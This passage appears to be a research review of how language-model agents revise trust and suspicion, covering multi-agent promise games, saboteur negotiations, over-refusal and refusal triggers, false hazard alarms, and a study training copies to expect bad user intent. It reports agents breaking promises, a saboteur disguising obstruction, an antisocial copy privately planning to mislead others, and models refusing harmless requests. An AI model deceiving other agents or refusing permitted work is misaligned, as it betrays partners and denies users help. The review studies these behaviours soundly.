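Trust can also rise after a bad start without any apology. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents announced their intentions before each of ten rounds and afterwards rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round, 6 percent in the second and 12 to 28 percent in later rounds. Their average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92. In a shared-pool game, promise-breaking fell to 8 percent by the end, and average trust rose from 1.00 to 4.19.

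So one terrible round didn't leave Claude permanently suspicious. By the end, partners were keeping most of their promises but still breaking some, so a final rating of 2.92 may not be too low. In the restaurant game, copies of GPT-5.2 broke at least 90 percent of their promises throughout, and their trust in one another stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. Shi and colleagues call the ratings directionally appropriate but not always well calibrated. Their groups went from bad behaviour to good, and a test of trust asymmetry would also need groups whose behaviour worsened by the same amount.

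### Trust in negotiation

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that keep explicit trust scores. Five parties negotiated a project over up to 15 rounds, and a deal passed if four of them accepted it. One party was secretly trying to prevent any agreement. The researchers told one or two of the other four, depending on the setting, to bargain hard. The same parties met in 20 negotiations, and after each one they updated their trust in the others on a scale from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. Most of the results concern Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both in versions that reason before answering.

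The agents usually identified the saboteur by the fifth negotiation. Whether their trust moved further up or down depended on how the researchers asked about it. In one method, each agent counted good and bad observations of every other party, and a formula turned the counts into a trust score. Trust in honest parties rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, while trust in the saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. The agents reported far less bad evidence about the saboteur than good evidence about the others, which is the opposite of a negativity bias.

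In a second method, the agents chose their own criteria and gave a score directly. Gemini's trust in the saboteur fell to about 0.2, while its trust in honest parties rose to only about 0.7. The same model appeared slow to lose trust with one method and quick to lose it with the other, so an experiment that used only one could have reported either kind of asymmetry, depending on the method. The saboteur was also disguising its behaviour, so its bad acts may have been weaker evidence than the honest parties' good ones.

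When the agents explained their criteria, they gave 73 to 77 percent of the weight to whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise, and at most 3.3 percent to obstruction. These reported weights may differ from what actually influenced the scores.

Agents that saw accurate trust scores but received no advice on using them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. With advice as well as scores, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points, from 45.5 to 68.5 percent. This gain depended on the scores being informative. When the researchers gave the advice but fixed every trust score at 0.5, Grok reached agreement in 49 percent of negotiations.

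Sarker and colleagues also gave Grok the advice together with trust scores that earlier agents had formed without that advice. With one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 points over the scores alone, so Grok improved mostly by using the same scores better. Gemini often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did but gained less. With two hard bargainers, neither the scores nor the advice significantly changed Gemini's agreement rate.

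A deal needed only four votes, so the saboteur couldn't block one alone. When Gemini agents had trust scores and two of them bargained hard, about 90 percent of the failed negotiations included a proposal that would have satisfied every honest party but failed because one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in voting no. That agent usually distrusted the saboteur, as it should have. But it recognised in only 0.8 percent of these cases that its own vote would decide the outcome because the saboteur was certain to vote no.

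## Refusals and false alarms

A cautious model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because the request contains the word "kill". Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal, and it can have several causes. The model may treat "kill" as stronger evidence of harm than it is and raise its estimate too far. It may estimate the harm correctly but refuse because its decision threshold is low. Or training may have tied certain words to refusal so closely that the model refuses without estimating harm at all. Only the first cause could count as unequal updating, and only if the model responds less to equally strong signs that a request is harmless.

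Current models do well on the older tests of over-refusal. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent thousands of harmless prompts to six models in August 2026, including Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models now refuse very few of the prompts in the classic tests. A separate screening program run by the provider blocked some requests. Those blocks are not evidence of the model's own judgement, and Jordan logged them separately.

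### Words that trigger refusal

Alarming wording can cause refusals even when a model's internal activity shows little sign of harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a test in which a model refused 59 percent of harmless prompts that sounded alarming and 8 percent of plain harmless ones. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, gave the alarming-sounding prompts a low harm score. Real harm still mattered more than wording in another test, which varied the two separately. In that test, 59 percent of harmful prompts in plain wording led to a refusal, compared with 12 percent of harmless prompts in alarming wording.

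Training can make even ordinary words trigger a refusal. Developers often teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A request for help with a fake testimonial video also contains the harmless phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and nothing in the training example separates them from the harmful part. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) use the term "refusal trigger" for what remains of such a request once the harmful content is removed.

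To test the idea, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to keep only the harmless content. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". GPT-4o then produced three more versions, each less similar to the original. The table shows the percentage of these harmless requests that two models refused before and after the refusal training. That training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers.

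| Harmless version | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the harmful request | 3.6 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| Reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 66.1 |
| Some details dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 62.3 |
| Only the general aim kept | 2.0 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the training requests. Llama 2 already refused fewer of the vaguer versions before the training, so distance from the training requests explains only part of the decline. Still, an exaggerated estimate of harm doesn't explain the filing cabinet example well. The later versions omit the word "legally", so a model that judged the request by its meaning should have found them slightly more suspicious.

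The clearest sign that models can refuse without estimating harm comes from a test with maths word problems. Xue and colleagues trained the Llama 3 model on refusals together with about 22,000 ordinary requests. It then refused 96 percent of the problems, none of which it had refused before. When they replaced the ordinary requests with 248 based on the refusal triggers, it refused only 1 percent of the problems, but it complied with between 2 and 8 percent of the harmful requests in three tests, up from at most 1.4 percent. The models were small and older, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". The experiment shows how triggers can form, but not how common they are in commercial models.

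The wording of refusals in training also affects how often a model answers harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained copies of several base models (models without post-training) on the same requests, changing only which parts of the refusals each copy saw. The table shows the percentage of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that two of the models then answered.

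| Refusals used in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and explanation | 40 | 52 |
| Stock statement only | 46 | 55 |
| Explanation only | 65 | 76 |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 75 | 84 |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the Llama model trained on both parts apologised and refused, while the one trained only on explanations gave instructions. A higher threshold for refusing could also produce more answers to harmless prompts, but it should let through more harmful requests too. On two simple sets of harmful requests, compliance rose slightly without the stock statement, from at most 2 percent to between 2 and 6 percent. On four harder sets, it was about the same with or without the statement, at 20 and 21 percent for Llama and 15 and 16 percent for Mistral. A higher threshold alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the results,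 and the models probably got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Starting an answer with an apology can also be enough to make a model refuse. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resembled them. When the model began its own answers, it refused 56.3 percent of the unsafe prompts and 5.5 percent of the safe ones. When the researchers started each answer with "I'm sorry", it refused 99.4 percent of the unsafe prompts and 89.1 percent of the safe ones. The apology contains no evidence about the request, so the model can't be refusing more often because it reasonably raised its estimate of harm. The 89.1 percent figure may be somewhat too high, because the text given to the grading program included the apology, which may have led it to count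 some helpful answers as refusals.

If training makes a model most likely to begin its answer to anything alarming with an apology, a refusal may follow almost automatically. This explanation best fits models with stock refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 percent of one sample of 144 unexplained refusals by GPT-4o were identical, whereas newer models give more varied refusals with reasons.

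### False alarms about household hazards

Agents also raise false alarms about physical danger. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell from a picture if a household robot's next action is risky. For example, watering a plant above a power strip is risky, but moving the strip away is safe, and so is watering the plant afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 83.3 percent of the safe scenes to be risky.

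On 329 real photographs, its overall accuracy was 58.4 percent. If about half the scenes were safe, a model that always answered "risky" would have scored about 50 percent. GPT-5.1, the newest chat model in the comparison, scored 55.8 percent, while people scored 85.6 percent on a sample of the scenes. The results don't show whether later models raise fewer false alarms.

The models named visually obvious dangers such as fire, electricity and sharp objects too often, and missed many risks of crushing, contamination and chemical exposure. A low threshold for warning should, by itself, produce more warnings about every kind of risk. This pattern looks more like a response to conspicuous objects, regardless of what the robot is about to do with them. But Choi and colleagues asked the models for verdicts rather than probabilities, so the models may still have overestimated the obvious risks.

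In a second test, the models checked each step of a robot's plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88 percent of the risky steps, but only 22 percent of its warnings were correct. Each correct warning came with about 3.5 false ones, so stopping at every warning is better than ignoring them all if a missed hazard does more than about 3.5 times as much harm as a needless stop. A house fire easily meets that condition. The main problem is that Gemini can't tell safe steps from risky ones well enough to avoid most of the stops. Two small models that Choi and colleagues trained for this task gave fewer false alarms but also caught fewer hazards.

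### When one refusal follows another

A single false alarm would matter more if it made the model refuse later requests too. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave three open models questions from two sets of mostly harmful requests, ordered so that neighbouring questions in each conversation were similar. A refusal was followed by another refusal about 90 percent of the time, while a non-refusal was followed by another non-refusal 67 to 70 percent of the time.

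Models refuse most questions in these sets, which lengthens any run of refusals, so long runs don't by themselves show that suspicion lasts longer than trust. The previous turn does change the chance of refusing the next question, which was about 90 percent after a refusal and 30 to 33 percent otherwise. But that gap of almost 60 points doesn't show whether a refusal pushes the model further from its usual behaviour than an answer does, because the study has no measurement without a previous turn.

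Much of the gap also comes from the order of the questions, since harmful questions usually appeared next to other harmful ones. The effect faded when Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics. They also gave Llama-3.1-8B the same question and varied only the model's earlier behavior. An earlier refusal then raised the chance of another by about 17 percentage points in one set and 5 in the other.

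It is reasonable for a model to remain somewhat suspicious after a user asks for something harmful. The request is evidence about the user's intentions, so a borderline request that follows it deserves more suspicion than the same request from a stranger. An experiment would show a bias only if the model's suspicion rose by more than this evidence justifies.

Jordan provides the missing comparison with no previous turn, using 60 questions that each ask for one negative opinion about a type of institution. The effect of having just refused something differed between model families. However, all nine models were less likely to answer after answering a harmless factual question on the same topic than with no previous turn, and the drop was statistically significant for seven. Opus 5's answer rate fell from 29.3 to 10.8 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.7 to 0.7 percent. A factual question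 isn't a threat cue, so suspicion is a poor explanation for this drop. Perhaps a factual exchange makes a model keep to facts and withhold opinions. Either way, researchers studying persistent refusal need a harmless earlier exchange as a control, or they will mistake a general effect of conversation for an effect of refusing.

Longer conversations can also change a model's position. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. After debating with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9 percent. When they had to choose an action instead, both changed about 40 percent of their choices. Four leading models also changed 13 to 27 percent of their political positions after only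 reading long political texts, without a debate.

These percentages don't separate changes towards caution from changes away from it. Geng and colleagues mention that Sonnet 4 often refused the disputed requests and was then more likely to persuade its partner that they might be harmful, so some of the changes were probably towards caution. But Salmani and Lewis (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that models can also become less cautious over long conversations, which counts against the idea that they only become more suspicious.

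### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

The smoke detector argument also supports accepting false alarms. If a chatbot tells someone having a heart attack not to worry, the person may die, while someone who visits a doctor unnecessarily loses an afternoon. A company that answers millions of health questions can't examine anybody, so it may reasonably prefer false alarms to missed emergencies.

Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment*, reply that this leaves out the harm that needless warnings do to anxious people. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may respond to a warning by repeatedly checking for symptoms, cleaning until their skin is damaged, or seeking tests that carry their own risks. Guo and colleagues cite research suggesting that 30 to 50 percent of people who look up health questions online have health anxiety.

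The two positions disagree partly about how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose a missed emergency is 99 times as harmful as a needless warning to an ordinary user. By the threshold formula given earlier, the model should warn the user whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1 percent. If a needless warning does five times as much harm to an anxious user, the threshold for that user rises to 5/(5 + 99), or 4.8 percent. In many of the cases that Guo and colleagues describe, the probability of an emergency is far below either threshold. For example, one user asks about rabies because a dog passed close by and might have touched them.

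In a small test of 21 such questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 19 percent and a large Qwen model in none. These numbers are rough, because one researcher, who had also helped write the questions, rated all the answers. One question came from a user whose doctors had found their chest pain harmless more than 20 times and had advised against seeking more reassurance. Gemini still gave the generic advice to see a doctor if worried. It may have failed to account for strong evidence of safety, or it may give this advice by default, however strong that evidence is.

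A misleading word can also raise a model's estimate of harm. In one example, a user had a small, deep wound from a softball bat and had heard that bats carry rabies. Gemini usually urged immediate medical attention and explained why contact with bats is dangerous. Qwen made the same mistake, but GPT-5 pointed out that sports equipment doesn't carry rabies. The word "bat" seems to have led Gemini and Qwen to infer a real danger, rather than triggering a stock response.

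Guo and colleagues accept that excessive caution may be a tolerable compromise while models are poor at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. In the long term, they propose improving the models' judgement, which would reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. This is more convincing than raising the threshold for an alarm, which would spare anxious users needless worry but miss more people who really are ill.

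### Testing warnings and reassurances in both orders

To find out why a model refuses, researchers need both its estimate of harm and its decision. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) comes close to measuring both. Gondil asked four models to rate the harm in 300 requests from 1 to 5 and to predict whether they would refuse, then made the same requests in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4 complied 60 times after predicting a refusal, but refused only three times after predicting it would comply. Researchers therefore need to observe what a model does and can't rely on its statement that it would refuse.

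The study can't show how the models revise their estimates, because Gondil added no evidence for or against harm. A better test would have the models give a probability and a decision after each new piece of evidence. Suppose a company's agent receives a request to delete old backups and, according to its instructions, 25 percent of such requests are malicious. The agent then learns that the request came from an unfamiliar device, which is true of 60 percent of malicious requests and 20 percent of legitimate ones. It also learns that the deletion is in the maintenance calendar, which is true of 20 percent of malicious requests and 60 percent of legitimate ones. Also according to the instructions, the two facts are independent within each kind of request.

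The warning triples the odds of malice and the reassurance divides them by three, so receiving both, in either order, should leave the probability at 25 percent. The agent earns three points for carrying out a legitimate request, loses five for carrying out a malicious one and gets nothing for refusing. It should therefore refuse only if the probability of malice is above 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5 percent. The table shows the stated probability, in percent, and the decision for six invented agents.

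| Agent | Start | After warning | Then reassurance | After reassurance | Then warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25, accepts | 50, refuses | 25, accepts | 10, accepts | 25, accepts |
| Counts warnings double | 25, accepts | 75, refuses | 50, refuses | 10, accepts | 50, refuses |
| Threshold too low (20 percent) | 25, refuses | 50, refuses | 25, refuses | 10, accepts | 25, refuses |
| Refuses at any alarming wording | 25, accepts | 50, refuses | 25, refuses | 10, accepts | 25, refuses |
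| Repeats an earlier refusal | 25, accepts | 50, refuses | 25, refuses | 10, accepts | 25, accepts |
| Counts the latest item double | 25, accepts | 75, refuses | 10, accepts | 3.6, accepts | 50, refuses |

If researchers always gave the warning first and recorded only the final decision, four of the six agents would look equally overcautious. Researchers can identify the agent that counts warnings double from its probabilities, the one with a low threshold from its decision at the start, and the one that repeats its refusals by reversing the order. To confirm that wording causes the fourth agent's overcaution, they could put an alarming word where it carries no information, such as in the name of the backup folder.

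The test needs many answers for each case. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused 40 to 60 percent of the time and concluded that models switch sharply from complying to refusing. But Gondil had only about three answers to each request, so the refusal rate could hardly be anything except 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The test also needs different wordings of each case, because GPT-5.2 responded consistently across rewordings only about 75 percent of the time.

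Asking for a probability may change the decision, since a model that has just written "25 percent" may act on that estimate when it otherwise would not. Some runs should therefore ask only for the decision. Others should give the warning and the reassurance together before the agent decides. If an agent still refuses when the reassurance comes after the warning, but accepts when both arrive together, its earlier refusal is a more likely cause of the later one than the warning itself.

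## Evidence from training and from inside the models

If an agent reacts unequally to evidence of danger and safety, the cause could be its pretraining text, its post-training, or how its network processes good and bad news. Post-training affects related behaviour. It changed how models state probabilities in Cho and Koshiyama's comparison, and it turned harmless phrases into refusal triggers in experiments by Xue and colleagues. A more relevant experiment, from October 2026, changed what a model expects of the people it deals with, then gave it evidence about particular people.

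### Copies trained to expect bad intentions

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented documents about why people use AI assistants. The documents were based on 1,625 realistic uses, such as a researcher asking for a survey of a field. Another model wrote four versions of each news article, policy brief or forum thread, which differed only in the users' main motive. In the "prosocial" version of one brief, researchers use literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public. In the "antisocial" version, they use the reviews to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In the third version, users pursue legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth they simply want the task done. Each copy was trained on about 12,000 documents that shared one type of motive, and the results are averages over three training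 runs.

The copies then classified the user's intent as positive, neutral or negative in requests for 300 tasks. Each task was written in three versions, with a benign purpose, a malicious purpose and a "dual-use" purpose that could be either. The antisocial copy gave negative intent an average probability of 78 percent for benign requests and 99 percent for dual-use ones. The other copies and the original model gave it at most 2 percent for benign requests and 23 percent for dual-use ones.

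The same suspicion appeared when people asked for advice. One user asked whether they were wrong not to help their husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model's reply described someone who felt unappreciated and wanted emotional balance, while the antisocial copy's reply described someone using the repair for "emotional leverage".

To test whether evidence about a user would change these judgements, Kumar and colleagues put five earlier requests from the same fictional person before the new one. In a helpful history, a college instructor might ask for a lesson outline that suits students at different levels, while in an exploitative one the instructor might ask for an outline that gives their own class an edge over the others. For dual-use requests, replacing a helpful history with an exploitative one did not change the probability of negative intent in the antisocial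 copy, but raised it by 9 percentage points in the original model and by 26 to 29 points in the other three trained copies.

### A darker prior or weaker updating

That zero doesn't prove that the antisocial copy ignores evidence, because its estimate was already at 99 percent and could barely rise. Suppose one copy estimates a 10 percent chance of negative intent after a helpful history and a 38 percent chance after an exploitative one. That is a rise of 28 points, and it multiplies the odds by 5.5. If a second copy's odds rise by the same factor, but its estimate after the helpful history is 99 percent, the exploitative history raises it only to 99.8 percent.

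In another test, Kumar and colleagues had models judge intent from the history alone. The results are better evidence that the antisocial copy's response to evidence also changed. A control copy, trained on stories of misfortunes that nobody had caused, put negative intent at 77 percent after an exploitative history and near zero after a helpful one. The antisocial copy put it between 85 and 95 percent regardless of the history.

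A higher prior probability of negative intent doesn't easily explain this. If "near zero" means 5 percent, the control copy's odds of negative intent were about 64 times as high after the exploitative history as after the helpful one. A copy that weighed the histories the same way and reached 95 percent after the exploitative one should be at 23 percent after the helpful one, but the antisocial copy never went below 85 percent. This calculation is rough because it uses averages. An extreme prior could still produce these figures if the antisocial copy was practically certain that most users had bad intentions and equally certain that a few did not. Comparing the log-odds for each user would help show whether an extreme prior is the explanation.

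Giving the history little weight could also be reasonable for a model that treated its training documents as true, since they describe exploitative people making ordinary requests. In one forum thread, someone says they only use an assistant to organise a calendar and write to their landlord. Another user replies that people most often send such emails to get around a rule or gain an advantage over somebody. If exploiters make harmless-looking requests as often as everyone else, those requests have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about intent. The training may therefore have changed the copy's estimate of how diagnostic requests are, as well as its prior.

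None of these figures compares the effect of warnings with that of reassurances. The reported revision is the difference between results after a bad history and after a good one, so a copy that reacted only to bad histories could have the same score as one that reacted only to good ones. Kumar and colleagues also ran every request without a history, so measuring how far each history moved the log-odds from that baseline would separate the two reactions. The strength of each history as evidence would still be unknown.

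### Money sent to people and devices

In the trust games, a model started with 10 dollars and chose how much to send to another player. The amount it sent was tripled, and the player could return some of it. Kumar and colleagues showed the model ten earlier exchanges in which the player had returned either a lot or little. In some versions, a random device with the same record decided how much came back. The table shows the average amount sent, in dollars.

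| Model | Person, generous record | Person, exploitative record | Device, generous record | Device, exploitative record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Prosocial copy | 8.6 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Antisocial copy | 7.3 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 7.2 |

The antisocial copy sent $0.08 to a person with an exploitative record and $7.19 to a device with the same record. Replacing a person's generous record with an exploitative one cut its transfers by about $7.20, compared with $4.30 for the prosocial copy and $2.30 for the original model. So although the antisocial copy barely revised its view of users' intentions, it did respond to other evidence. One possible reason for the difference is that the trust-game records list what people did with money, while the request histories contain only what users asked for.

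The antisocial copy's transfers to the device are evidence against a general sensitivity to danger. A device that has returned little in ten exchanges is a poor bet even though it has no bad intentions, but the copy sent it more than either of the other models did. The copy seems to have learned to distrust people specifically.

The prosocial copy sent more money when the player's record of exploitation was longer. After three exploitative exchanges, both the prosocial and the antisocial copy sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial copy still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial copy sent $4.30, even though the longer record contained the same three exchanges plus seven more and so was stronger evidence against the player. A long list of people sending money may make sending look like the normal move. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit the choices of the original model,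 which sent $1.54 to a person with no record and $3.93 to one with ten exploitative exchanges.

Transfers are also an imperfect measure of belief. When the other player was an AI-assistant user with ten generous exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial copies both expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. But the prosocial copy sent about $8.60 and the antisocial copy $3.70. This difference must have come largely from something other than their expectations, such as how willing each copy was to take a risk or to benefit the other player.

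### What else the training changed

The antisocial copy also began to behave worse itself, so it is hard to attribute its choices to suspicion alone. A model that has become exploitative may keep its money whether or not it trusts the other player. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help), the antisocial copy scored 0.79 on benign requests, compared with 0.87 for the original model, and 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03. It was therefore more suspicious of users but also more willing to help those with bad intentions. In a game where five agents share a lake, four copies of the original model and one antisocial copy ran out of fish before the twelfth month in all 15 runs, and the antisocial copy privately planned to mislead the others each time.

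The negative tone of the documents was not enough to produce the suspicion, since the copy trained on stories of misfortune judged users' intentions much as the original model did. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether negative emotion inside the network caused the distrust. They used steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity. The pattern they added was associated with anger, disgust, fear and sadness. The prosocial and antisocial copies normally differed by $1.66 in the amount they sent. Steering by up to four times the natural difference in this pattern changed the amount by at most $0.13, although much stronger steering changed it more.

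A small share of antisocial text was enough to change the copies' stated beliefs. Copies trained on 1 percent antisocial text and 99 percent ordinary web pages endorsed the antisocial account of users 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for copies trained on web pages alone. That 1 percent was about 130 documents, each repeated about three times. Transfers to an unfamiliar person changed much less, from $4.38 at a 1 percent share to $3.51 at 100 percent. The copies did not judge users' requests in these tests, so the results don't show that 130 documents would make a model suspicious of benign requests.

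Kumar and colleagues repeated much of the work with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Its copies also adopted the account of users in their documents, and the antisocial copy again sent less to an unfamiliar person, $1.10 compared with $3.40 for the prosocial copy. But the antisocial copy predicted slightly higher returns, $13.20 compared with $12.60. When a person and a device had the same exploitative record, it sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device, a much smaller gap than in Qwen. The OLMo results don't include the test of users' intent, so the 78 percent figure comes from Qwen alone.

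Both models are small enough to train on a single graphics processor, all the partners were simulated, and the documents were far more one-sided than real reports about AI use. In an exploratory survey, five frontier models all named legitimate self-advancement as AI users' most common motive, which is far from the antisocial copy's beliefs.

The experiment shows that training can change a model's prior about people, and perhaps how much weight it gives to what they say. Testing whether training can make a model update unequally on evidence of danger and evidence of safety would require different documents. These could all describe the same share of bad users but differ in how reliably bad behaviour indicates a bad user, or in how reliably good behaviour indicates a good one.

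### Where good and bad news appear in the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) investigated which layers matter most for good and bad news in three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters). The study used 100 sets of sentences about events such as being accepted to a PhD programme, being rejected, or just receiving an email about it.

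The method, activation patching, copies a model's internal activity at one layer from one run into another. Venkatesh ran a model on the sentence about acceptance and copied one layer's activity into a run on the neutral sentence about the email. If this made the model more likely to continue with words such as "congratulations" and less likely to use words such as "sorry", that layer carried information about the good news. The effect of good news peaked 53 to 66 percent of the way through the network, and that of bad news at 14 to 27 percent.

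Venkatesh compares this to negativity bias but also gives a simpler explanation. Words such as "rejected", "failed" and "denied" are distinctive, so a model may recognise them in its early layers without much context. Good outcomes may take more context to recognise.

The early peak for bad news is also less certain than the late one for good news. Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in the score for positive words. Bad news should lower that score, so if the calculation keeps the sign, the maximum would be the layer where bad news lowered it least. Using the magnitude of the effect, which the paper also mentions, would avoid this problem. The steering results are another reason to doubt the early peak. Steering with a good-news pattern made the response more positive for 92 to 100 percent of neutral sentences. The bad-news pattern, taken from the early layers,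 had only a weak effect in the two Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model.

Even if a model processes bad news first, it may not give that news more weight, because the final answer depends on what all the layers contribute. Suppose an early layer adds 1.10 to the log-odds of danger because of a warning, and a late layer subtracts 1.10 because of a reassurance. The total change is zero, as it would be if the model processed the reassurance first. Later layers can also amplify or cancel an early signal.

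In Venkatesh's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the response to bad news peaked earlier, but good news changed the score more, by 4.8 compared with 4.0. With a different list of positive and negative words, the changes were 3.1 for good news and 9.2 for bad news, so the comparison of sizes depends heavily on which words the researcher counts. A rejection letter also isn't a threat cue, so neither result shows how a model would revise its estimate of how likely a partner or a file is to be unsafe.

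### How models rate gains and losses

Models often rate gains as more intense than equal losses, which is the opposite of what negativity bias predicts. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose between 20 pence and 12 pounds, on a scale from -50 to +50. They don't treat the answers as evidence that models feel anything. When each amount appeared in its own prompt, eight of nine post-trained models generally rated gains more strongly. Gemini 3 Flash rated small gains at about +38 and losses of the same size at about -10. People in an earlier study with the same task rated the two about equally.

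The imbalance mostly disappeared when two of the models rated all the amounts in one prompt. GPT-5-nano treated gains and losses alike, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. The imbalance was also largely absent when the models chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts. Across the nine models, a loss counted 0.88 to 1.59 times as much as an equal gain, compared with about 2.25 times in the classic estimate for people.

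Seeing other outcomes also made the models more sensitive to the size of an amount. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with the equation

$$\text{size of rating} = \beta \times \text{amount}^{\rho},$$

with separate values of $\beta$ and $\rho$ for gains and losses. A $\rho$ of 1 makes the rating proportional to the amount. For GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, $\rho$ was between about 0.16 and 0.20 when each outcome stood alone, so a tenfold increase in the amount made the rating only about 1.5 times as strong. When the models saw all the amounts together, $\rho$ rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and the same increase made the rating 7 to 10 times as strong. If judgements of danger worked this way, an agent that saw one alert at a time would react almost as strongly to a trivial alert as to a serious one. Showing it several alerts together could correct this.

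The stronger ratings for gains may not come from post-training alone. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which had no post-training, showed the same pattern, with a $\beta$ of 36.9 for gains and 28.3 for losses. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary, and it comes from a single base model. If other base models show the same pattern, it probably comes at least partly from pretraining text.

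### What models keep when they retell a story

Human writing could also teach models to favour bad news. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested for this preference in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They had ChatGPT (9 January 2023 version) shorten a story, then shorten its own summary two more times. They ran five of these chains in each experiment and counted which details remained.

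In a story about a flight to Australia, ChatGPT kept a larger share of the negative details than of the positive ones, a difference of about 12 percentage points. It also tended to put a negative interpretation on ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, who could be helping her or robbing her.

Warnings of danger had a much larger effect than other bad news. In another experiment, ChatGPT passed on statements about products such as a running shoe. It kept warnings, such as one that the strap could cause sprained ankles, about 52 points more often than other statements. It kept unpleasant facts, such as that the fabric might smell, only 7 points more often than neutral ones. But the task was to help a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a warning about injuries is useful to a buyer. The result therefore shows that ChatGPT treated the warnings as important, but doesn't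 show that it overestimated the chance of injury.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute these preferences to the training text, which they say contains more negative and threatening stories because people prefer to pass them on. But they didn't compare models trained on different texts, and they tested only one version of ChatGPT, mostly with one instruction. Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the preferences can appear without a long chain of summaries.

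Later work found less sign of a drift towards the negative. In 2024, *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reported that the emotional tone of ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable in a study with 1,068 human raters. The two findings are compatible because Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted only the details that survived retelling. A model can keep more of the negative details while adding enough new material to leave the overall tone unchanged.

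In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used much longer chains, in which Gemini 3.0 Flash passed on the "important parts" of a text 100 times. Some of the texts were posts about changing jobs, written to express different emotions. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), angry posts moved from 1.3 to 2.2 and disgusted ones from 1.0 to 4.1, while joyful posts hardly changed, from 7.0 to 6.8. Anxiety, however, was still the main emotion in 96 percent of the chains that began with it. In texts about two policy disputes, arguments for and against the proposals kept about the same share of their key content, 19 and 20 percent.

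The model, instruction and texts all differed from those in the 2023 study, so this result can't show whether newer models have lost ChatGPT's preference for warnings about danger.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that texts written with different degrees of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence. In a team of agents, a rumour about a partner and a confirmed failure could then sound equally reliable by the time they reach the last agent. That agent would misjudge how strong the evidence was even if it followed Bayes' rule exactly.
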